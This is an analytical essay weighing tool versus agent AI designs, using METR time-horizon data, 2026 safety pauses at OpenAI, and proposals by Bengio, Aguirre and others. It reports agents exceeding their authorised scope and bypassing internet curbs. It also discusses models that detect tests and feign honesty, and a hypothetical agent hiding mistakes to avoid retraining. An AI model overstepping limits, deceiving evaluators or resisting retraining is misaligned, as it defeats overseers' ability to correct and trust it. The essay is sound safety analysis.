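METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a task the models can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The models run commands, see what happens and try again, so the result shows how well a model works as an agent. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) added a figure of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

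The "or more" is there because METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything above 16 hours. The measure also requires only a 50% success rate. If a project consists of four such tasks in a row, and the model has an even chance at each, it will finish the whole project only 6% of the time. The tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, while much office work has neither.

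Still, "extremely non-agentic" no longer fairly describes the best language models. In 2023, one participant set a five-year deadline for models to carry out a long series of actions, and they can already do so with two years left. It is less clear whether models keep learning as they work.

AI that can act alone isn't necessarily used that way. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%, so many seem to be adopting agents in the hope of benefits they haven't yet seen. "Scaling up" could also describe a bank that lets agents approve loans or one that lets them book meeting rooms, so the figures don't show how much authority companies give them.

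Two AI companies have published figures on how much of their own research they leave to agents. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI said in the same month that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that a person had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

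Companies that sell agents reported these figures themselves, and their researchers are probably more willing than most people to trust an agent. Even so, the figures don't describe pure agents. A person who steps in halfway through a six-hour task supervises much less than Karnofsky's user, who reads every plan before anything happens, but much more than someone who only collects the result.

### When a company takes the tools away

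There has also been pressure in the other direction. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic acted beyond what the companies had authorised, in some cases affecting other organisations.

OpenAI responded in August by announcing a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, September 2026). After another incident in September, the company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new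 AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

The word "tool" is confusing here because, in the AI industry, "tool use" means that a model can run programs, search the web or change files. So when OpenAI stopped tool use, it removed much of what made its best models agents and left them closer to tools in Karnofsky's sense.

That lends some support to Karnofsky's old claim that people can separate working out an action from carrying it out. It also shows that a company can resist the commercial pressure Gwern described, because OpenAI gave up a release that would presumably have earned it a lot of money.

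But OpenAI apparently still wants to build agents and expects to make them safe enough, since it said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Other companies can continue during the pause. Gwern expected fear of rare disasters to delay agents without removing the reasons to build them, and events so far in 2026 fit that prediction well.

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, doubts that anyone can steer AI development away from agents towards a very different and safer kind of system. He thinks it would be very hard to make the alternative competitive enough, and he has other hopes that seem more achievable. This is only his judgement, but it counts against proposals like Scientist AI. The pauses might make such a change somewhat easier, because a company that can't safely run its best agent has a new reason to want a trustworthy monitor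 for it.

### Whether agents can be friendly

This is strong evidence about what people build. Companies made agents as soon as language models were good enough, and incidents that embarrassed two leading developers have so far led to delays. Anyone who put P(agent) at 50% in 2012 should now put it a good deal higher, at least for systems like today's. The evidence about P(friendly | agent) is weaker and mixed.

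Some developments since 2012 are encouraging. In 2017 Soares used the task of filling a cauldron to show how hard it is to give an AI even a simple goal. An AI with only that goal may flood the room, since more water always makes it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. A commenter on *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* argued in 2023 that a robot running on a language model would fill the cauldron without flooding anything or hurting anyone, and would stop if asked. Another commenter explained this by saying that such models learn by imitating what people write, so they pick up what people mean by an instruction, and "fill the cauldron" doesn't mean "make it as certain as possible that the cauldron is full".

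That is a success, and people who worried about AI in 2012 mostly didn't expect it to come so easily. One reply was that this success would be no comfort if somebody trained a system that planned very well and relentlessly pursued a single goal. Reinforcement learning on long tasks could conceivably move models in that direction.

Thorstad (2026), the philosopher who gave the lowest figures among Carlsmith's reviewers, makes a broader case for optimism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Many arguments for danger assume that because power helps with almost any goal, agents with all sorts of goals will seek it. Thorstad grants that power is useful but denies that this conclusion follows. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that a case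 for catastrophe must also show that AI agents would want power so much, and care about everything else so little, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

Thorstad doesn't think the standard examples of AI going wrong show this. In one, an agent learned to collect keys in a game where it was supposed to open chests. The agent was a simple system with no understanding of the game's purpose, whereas any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. In another, a thought experiment, an AI gives everyone on Earth tumours because that is the quickest way to test cancer drugs. Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider doing this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

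Thorstad is right that a misplaced goal is far from a wish to rule the world. The conversation with GPT-4o is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model can give a morally decent answer, as a dishonest job applicant also can. The agents that exceeded their authority in 2026 ran on much more capable models. Those models could very likely have explained why an agent should stay within its instructions, so a lack of moral knowledge probably wasn't the problem. But exceeding authority to complete an assigned task is very different from seeking permanent power over humanity, so the incidents don't refute Thorstad's main point.

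They fit one of Carlsmith's expectations rather well. He gave a 35% chance that agents wouldn't cause a trillion dollars of damage even if the earlier steps in his argument were true, partly because he expected a good number of "warning shots" first. Those help only if people respond adequately, and OpenAI's pauses are one of the first real tests of whether they will. The company did respond, which is more than some pessimists predicted, but after the August pause it continued towards a new release until its own tests went badly.

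### From hours to superintelligence

We can learn very little about superintelligence from this record. Carlsmith points out that an agent's behaviour depends on its abilities and circumstances as well as its objectives. Today's agents work under people who can read their logs, take away their access and switch them off. An agent with bad long-term goals would have a reason to behave well while people could still correct it, so good behaviour now is only modest evidence of how a system that nobody could correct would behave.

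The difference in scale is also large. Genewein and colleagues' bar for superintelligence is to beat ten years of work by tens of thousands of experts. Even one expert working 2,000 hours a year would put in 20,000 hours over that time, which is 1,250 times METR's 16 hours. The time horizon would have to double a little over ten times to reach 20,000 hours. METR's January table has it doubling every 89 days since 2024, and at that rate it would get there in about two and a half years.

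Nobody should put much trust in that extrapolation, because METR can't yet measure its starting point. Even if it turned out to be right, it would show only that an agent could succeed about half the time at work that would take one expert ten years. The agent might still do that work no better than a tool built with the same resources, and it might no longer stop when asked.

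## From probabilities about designs to safety strategy

Nobody has reliable estimates of how likely a superintelligent agent or tool is to be friendly. But people who disagree about these probabilities can still agree on how to combine them, and combining them shows why someone can expect friendly AI to be an agent and still prefer to work on tools.

### The agents' share of friendly AI

The chance that an AI is both an agent and friendly is P(agent) × P(friendly | agent). It is also P(friendly) × P(agent | friendly), because the order makes no difference. Setting these equal and dividing by P(friendly) gives Bayes' theorem:

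P(agent | friendly) = P(agent) × P(friendly | agent) / P(friendly).

P(friendly) is the sum of the probabilities of a friendly agent, a friendly tool and a friendly AI of any other kind. The table below gives invented numbers for the case where only one advanced AI matters.

| Design | Chance that people build it | Chance that it is friendly if built | Chance of both | Share of friendly AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
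| Agent | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 50% |
| Tool | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 21% |
| Hybrid | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 29% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.28 | 100% |

A friendly AI is most likely to be an agent here because people are so much more likely to build agents, even though a tool is three times as likely to turn out friendly.

The odds form of the theorem compares two designs directly, without P(friendly):

P(agent | friendly) / P(tool | friendly) = [P(agent) / P(tool)] × [P(friendly | agent) / P(friendly | tool)].

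People are seven times as likely to build an agent as a tool, and an agent is a third as likely as a tool to be friendly, so the odds that a friendly AI is an agent rather than a tool are 7 × 1/3, or 7 to 3. Friendly agents would stay ahead even if tools were certain to be friendly, because friendly tools would have a probability of only 0.10, against 0.14 for friendly agents. But the order would reverse if we put an agent's chance of being friendly at 5% instead of 20%. Friendly agents would then have a probability of 0.035, against 0.06 for friendly tools.

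It also helps to compare P(agent | friendly) with P(agent). In the table, learning that the AI is friendly lowers the chance that it is an agent from 70% to 50%, because agents are less likely to be friendly than the average system. If agents were more likely to be friendly than average, the chance would go up. So a forecaster who gives both numbers shows whether she thinks agents are relatively safe, which she wouldn't show by saying only that friendly AI will probably be an agent.

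The answer also depends on how we classify hybrids. If they count as agents, the agents' share of friendly AI rises to 79% (0.22/0.28). If they count as tools, agents and tools have 50% each. Counting hybrids as agents also makes agents look safer, even though the systems themselves haven't changed. The larger category has a 0.90 chance of being built and a 0.22 chance of being built and friendly, so an agent, if built, now has a 24% chance of being friendly. Bengio's planned agent, which contains a predictor without goals, is the sort of system that could be classified either way.

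### What an improvement is worth

The total chance of a friendly AI matters more for choosing what to work on than the agents' share of it. The total in the table is 0.28. Making agents 10 percentage points more likely to be friendly adds 0.70 × 0.10, or 0.07. Making AI 10 points more likely to be a tool instead of an agent adds 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.20), or 0.04. Making tools 10 points more likely to be friendly adds only 0.01, because people probably won't build a tool.

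Making agents safer and building more tools would both help, but the first would raise the agents' share to 60% and the second would lower it to about 38%. The share would also rise, to 58%, if tools became as dangerous as agents, which would be bad. So neither a high share nor a low one is worth aiming for.

These gains don't include costs. If making agents 10 points safer cost $7 billion and moving 10 points of probability to tools cost $2 billion, each billion dollars would add 0.01 of probability through the first project and 0.02 through the second. A 10-point change may also be feasible for one project but not the other, which can't be determined from this calculation.

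The gains also depend on one another. Once agents have a 30% chance of being friendly, moving 10 points from agents to tools adds 0.03 instead of 0.04. Someone who expects alignment research to go well should therefore give up less to keep agents off the market. Making tools safe also becomes more valuable if people become more likely to build them.

### Safe designs or careful builders

Moving to tools gains 0.04 only if a developer who switches gets the full 60% chance of a friendly system. That developer's chance may be lower if only careful developers build tools, because some of the 60% would then be due to their care.

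In one set of 100 possible futures that matches the table, careful developers build all ten tools, and six are friendly. They also build ten of the 70 agents, and five of those are friendly. Careless developers build the other 60 agents, and nine are friendly. In total, 14 of the 70 agents are friendly, which is still 20%.

If a law makes careless developers build tools instead of agents in ten of those futures, and a careless developer's tool is friendly 25% of the time, the ten tools give 2.5 friendly systems on average. The ten agents would have given 1.5. The law therefore adds 0.01 to the chance of a friendly AI, a quarter of the increase inferred from the table. A tool is only 10 points likelier to be friendly than an agent when the same kind of developer builds both (60% against 50% for careful developers, and 25% against 15% for careless ones). The rest of the 40-point gap arises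 because careful developers build most of the tools and careless developers build most of the agents.

Statisticians call this confounding. P(friendly | tool) describes the tools that people choose to build, but a lawmaker needs P(friendly | do(tool)), the chance that a tool is friendly when someone requires a developer to build one.

There is some reason to expect the problem in practice. In their 2025 paper on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues write that less cautious developers run a greater risk of losing control, and that competitive pressure is one cause of carelessness. That pressure would tempt developers both to skimp on testing and to pick the design that sells best, which Gwern expects to be an agent.

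The bias could also make tools look less safe than they are, if rich companies with large safety teams build the agents and small firms with no safety staff build the tools. A law might also come with inspections that make careless developers more careful, in which case it would gain more than 0.01. There are no superintelligences to observe, so anyone who gives a number for P(friendly | tool) should at least say who they imagine building the tool.

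### How success would be reached

The table also assumes that only one system matters. If ten developers each build an agent with a 90% chance of being friendly, and the chances are independent, all ten will be friendly only 35% of the time. If nine of them switch to tools that are certain to be friendly, the chance that all ten systems are friendly rises only to 90%, because the tenth developer still has an agent. The tools might warn people about that agent, but somebody would have to stop it. And if one new developer builds such an agent every year, after ten years the chance that all ten new agents are friendly is again 35%.

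Eli Lifland, the forecaster who put the risk at 30% in his review of Carlsmith's argument, thinks people tend to neglect this. He compares the problem to a strategy board game, where players often aim for a position from which they are confident of winning. For AI, that would be a position where aligned systems are well established and there is almost no chance that anyone will create a disastrous misaligned one. Carlsmith instead lists the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Lifland worries that readers of such a list will ask whether one dangerous system, or one group of them, would disempower humanity, rather than how likely the world is to reach a state where no developer deploys a system that does.

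He also suggests an intermediate position people might aim for. The main developers would slow down, and aligned AIs that aren't APS systems would watch for dangerous AIs. Similar AIs or whole brain emulations (detailed computer copies of human brains) would do a great deal of alignment research.

Carlsmith answered that estimating the chance of a near-ideal outcome would mean considering too much else, including misuse of aligned AI and disasters unrelated to AI. He agreed that it's important to reach a state where nobody deploys a system that disempowers humanity. Lifland replied that even someone interested only in obvious catastrophes needs to know which states are stable enough to prevent them.

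As Lifland accepts, the two approaches should give the same probability if people calculate it correctly. His point about bias is plausible but hard to test. For choosing a strategy, though, his question seems clearly better, because a plan can reduce this year's danger without protecting against a developer who appears next year.

### Aligning agents directly

The leading AI companies mostly follow this strategy. They build agents, look for bad behaviour and try to train it out. Another argument for it comes from Greenblatt, who has doubts about steering AI towards a very different design because he thinks such a design would struggle to compete.

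Its main attraction is the 0.70 in the table. If people are going to build agents anyway, a method that makes agents safer will apply to most of what they build, and nobody has to give up a profitable product. It also offers an answer to Lifland's question, because friendly agents could help defend people against unfriendly ones. Bengio and colleagues accept part of this argument, although they favor non-agents. They write that a safe superintelligent agent may be necessary to counter a rogue system, which could appear if a hostile group turned a non-agentic AI into an agent. They think treaties can make this less likely but can't rule it out.

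Anyone relying on this strategy has to believe that researchers can make agents safe while people can still correct them, and that researchers can tell whether they have succeeded. Bengio doubts the second claim. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he described the companies' approach as a game of cat and mouse that they are likely to lose. The best models can often detect when they are being tested, so a model that looks honest may only be pretending.

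Another doubt is whether each generation of AI can align the next. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, illustrates the problem with a story in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). A fern charms a first-grader into looking after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who does the same for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each step may seem to work, but what the company finally does will depend on how much its leaders happen to care about ferns, and hardly at all on the instructions.

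In the story, each person arrives with interests of their own, whereas developers at least try to shape what an AI wants. But the story still shows why many fairly reliable steps might not be enough. If each generation passes on the right goals 95% of the time, and nobody can repair a failure, the goals will survive ten generations only about 60% of the time. People who could detect failures and try again would do much better, so the argument depends on whether they can detect them.

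An aligned agent can also be unfriendly, because its owners may use it badly. Suppose aligned agents are friendly half the time and misaligned ones never are. Raising the chance of alignment from 40% to 60% then raises the chance of friendliness only from 20% to 30%. The 0.07 gain above would require this 20-point increase in the chance of alignment. Aguirre similarly says that many of the dangers, such as a few companies or governments gaining enormous power, would remain even if researchers solved alignment.

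### Holding back agents and building tools

Aguirre wants governments to prevent the most dangerous kind of AI and encourage other kinds. The most dangerous kind, in his view, combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Such an AI could replace people wholesale, and a superintelligent version would be beyond anyone's control. He would require developers to show that a system lacks at least one of these traits or that people can reliably control it.

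Aguirre calls what remains "Tool AI", a broader category than Karnofsky's. It includes a program that bids in auctions without asking anyone, because it can't do much else. He would treat a self-driving car as fairly manageable for the same reason, although the car is plainly an agent. Under his definition, some of the safest agents would therefore belong in the table's "tool" row. He would also allow highly capable systems that only answer questions, but he wants limits on computing power that would rule out superintelligence for now.

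The limits would cover the total computation that goes into an AI's output and the speed at which the AI runs. He suggests starting with limits of 10^27 operations in total and 10^20 operations per second. The first was more than anyone had used to train a system when he wrote. Developers would have to report anything above 1% of either limit.

Aguirre thinks governments could enforce this because so few companies make the necessary hardware. Only one makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips. The chips could also contain security features, much as phones do. For example, an inspector could send a chip a message that only that chip can sign, then time how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within about 300 kilometres of the inspector.

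He also wants to change liability law, which he thinks countries could do sooner than set up a new regulator. Developers of systems with the dangerous combination would have to pay for any harm, whether or not they were at fault, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. Developers of weaker, narrower or more passive systems could apply to be covered by the ordinary rules. Confounding is less of a problem for this part of his plan than it would be for a simple ban on agents, because liability gives careless developers a reason to be careful as well as a reason to build something else.

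His best argument is that people can wait to build AGI until they know how to make it safe, and nearly everyone will still get the benefits, whereas if they rush they may lose everything. He also expects tools to provide most of the benefits in the meantime, and points out that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of GPT-4.

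"Nearly everyone" leaves out the people who would die before the delay ended. Aguirre calls slower progress against disease "a real cost", but argues that cures would be of little use in a world war or a collapsed society. The case for waiting therefore depends on how dangerous it would be to go ahead. Someone who thought agents had a 95% chance of being friendly, and expected them to cure cancer ten years sooner, could reasonably decide not to wait.

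The strategy also needs a lasting agreement. Aguirre says the United States and China, at least, would have to decide for themselves that they don't want superintelligence, because great powers have seldom been stopped from developing a technology they badly wanted. They would then need a treaty with inspections so that neither had to trust the other.

Improvements in software would make this treaty less effective over time. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computation needed to recognise images to a given standard fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If advanced AI improved at the same rate, after five years a system within the limit could do what would have taken nearly 100 times as much computation at the start. He accepts that governments might have to lower the limits, and that the amount of computation might eventually stop being a useful guide to what a system can do.

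Another difficulty is that tools can become agents. Aguirre concedes in a note that it may be hard to make a very capable and general system that people can't easily turn into an autonomous one. He suggests training systems that are bad at planning, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Either might work, but an oracle that avoids those questions wouldn't help Karnofsky's hypothetical user, who mainly wants to know what to do.

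Aguirre still supports the strategy. In May 2026 he discussed a newer series of essays in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* and argued for tools built for particular purposes, with limits on access and guardrails outside the system.

The Foresight Institute, another nonprofit, has published a scenario in which people take a similar path. In the scenario, which runs to 2035, people get many of the benefits they expect from AGI by improving systems that assist them and have limited ability to act alone. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviewing experts, and 13 people, including Aguirre, contributed interviews or comments. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes this scenario and a companion about decentralised technology as starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements".

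Nearly every expert the institute interviewed preferred a future with tools, at least in the near term. The institute chose whom to interview, so the sample isn't representative. The result surprised a commenter who had run a survey on an effective altruism forum, where only one of 39 votes was for banning agents, though the commenter added that the survey had implied a permanent ban. Someone replying for the project agreed that this probably mattered, since the experts seemed to see tools mostly as an interim solution that would keep options open until society was better prepared for AGI.

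If so, many of them could support Aguirre's limits now and still expect friendly AI to be an agent in the end, because they want people to build tools first. The scenario then needs a way to use the extra time, or it will only postpone the problem.

### Using non-agents to make later agents safe

One use for the time would be to have non-agentic AI help with alignment research. Karnofsky suggested this in 2012, Lifland includes it in his intermediate position, and Bengio and colleagues list it among the main uses of Scientist AI. Bengio's group would ask it whether it is possible to build a safe superintelligent agent and, if so, how. They think asking an untrusted agent would be dangerous, because it might propose a design with hidden flaws that served its own goals.

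Research involves doing things as well as answering questions. Bengio and colleagues propose dividing the work so that it doesn't need an agent. The predictor would keep track of several competing theories, a program trained for the purpose would suggest experiments to distinguish between them, and people would carry out the experiments and add the results to the data. The predictor would also check each experiment for danger.

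An experiment is worth more if it is likely to reduce uncertainty more. Suppose an agent hides its mistakes, and researchers think it equally likely that it has learned that graders like confident answers or that it is trying to avoid retraining. They could convince the agent that nobody will retrain it and see whether it still hides mistakes. If the chance that it does is 90% under the first theory and 10% under the second, either result will make one theory nine times as likely as the other. The uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the experiment is worth 0.53 bits. Asking the agent why it hides mistakes might be worth nothing, because it could give the same innocent answer under either theory.

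A non-agent used in this way is worth more than its row in the table shows. Making tools safer added only 0.01 because people rarely built them. But if there is an even chance that a trustworthy predictor arrives in time, and it would make agents 10 percentage points more likely to be friendly, it adds 0.5 × 0.07, or 0.035, on average, even if nobody uses it for anything else.

This strategy requires the predictor to become good enough at research, and honest enough, before companies build agents that nobody can correct. Companies also have to wait for it, or at least listen to it. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio's most urgent request to AI companies was not to let untrusted AI design the next generation of AI. Wiblin, the interviewer, thought they would probably do so anyway and justify it by saying the AI had monitored itself and flagged nothing. Anthropic estimates that Claude already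 leads a quarter of its AI research, which suggests Wiblin may be right.

The prediction might also be that nobody could build a safe superintelligent agent. People who had planned to rely on such an agent's help would then need Aguirre's strategy after all, and would have to make it last much longer.

### Work that helps whatever people build

Some work is useful for every design, and Yudkowsky's claim that tools and agents need many of the same specialists is one reason to do it. For instance, if researchers could tell what a neural network internally represents as true, they could check a tool's forecasts, an agent's plans or the predictor inside a hybrid. Better security would make it harder for criminals to steal any of these systems.

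Bengio also recommends political work. He told 80,000 Hours that a single company or government with superintelligent AI would be too tempting a target for people who want power. He would prefer a coalition of countries, democracies at first, that developed AI together, shared the benefits and promised not to use it to dominate others. He also wants research on how countries that distrust each other could verify that they are keeping an agreement. Such a coalition would be useful whether it ran agents or tools, since either could help a dictator.

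In the table, making every design 10 percentage points more likely to be friendly adds 0.10 to the overall probability of friendly AI, while doing so for agents alone adds 0.07. General work that raised every design's chance of being friendly by 7 points would therefore match specialised work that raised agents' chance by 10. General work is also less sensitive to errors in the forecast of which design people will build. If the real chance that people build an agent were 40%, the specialised work would add only 0.04, but the general work would still add 0.07.

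Safety work can help with several designs only if they share the problem it addresses. Teaching an agent not to disable its off switch does nothing for a route planner, and making a drug-discovery tool's explanations easier to follow may do nothing for an agent that trades shares in microseconds. Work broad enough to help with every design may also help too little with the hardest case. Someone who thinks agents will fail mainly because they resist correction should probably work on that problem directly, even though the result would be useless for tools.

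### Trying several approaches

Bengio thinks people should try several approaches at once. He told 80,000 Hours that it would be foolish to spend everything on patching today's systems when the stakes are so high and people know so little about what will work. He considers even a 1% chance that everyone dies unacceptable. That is a reason to address the risk, but it doesn't show how to divide the money among the approaches.

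Whether to split a safety budget between approaches depends on how quickly extra spending stops helping and on whether the approaches would fail together. Suppose one approach has a 30% chance of success with the whole budget. If two such approaches would each have a 20% chance with half the budget, and their chances are independent, splitting the money gives a 36% chance that at least one succeeds. If each would have only a 15% chance, splitting gives about 28%, so it would be better to fund one. Splitting also helps less if both approaches depend on the same thing. For example, aligned agents and AI guardrails might both fail because nobody can define harm well enough, whereas a limit on computing power doesn't need that definition.

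The strategies can also interfere with each other. Aguirre warns that once a company has spent a fortune building a powerful system, it will be under enormous pressure to use it. A laboratory that builds the most advanced agents to learn how to align them therefore makes it harder to hold agents back. Aguirre's proposed limits could also hamper Bengio, because they apply to any large system, agent or not. A treaty might give LawZero several more years to develop Scientist AI, but then stop it from training a version large enough to advise anybody about superintelligence.
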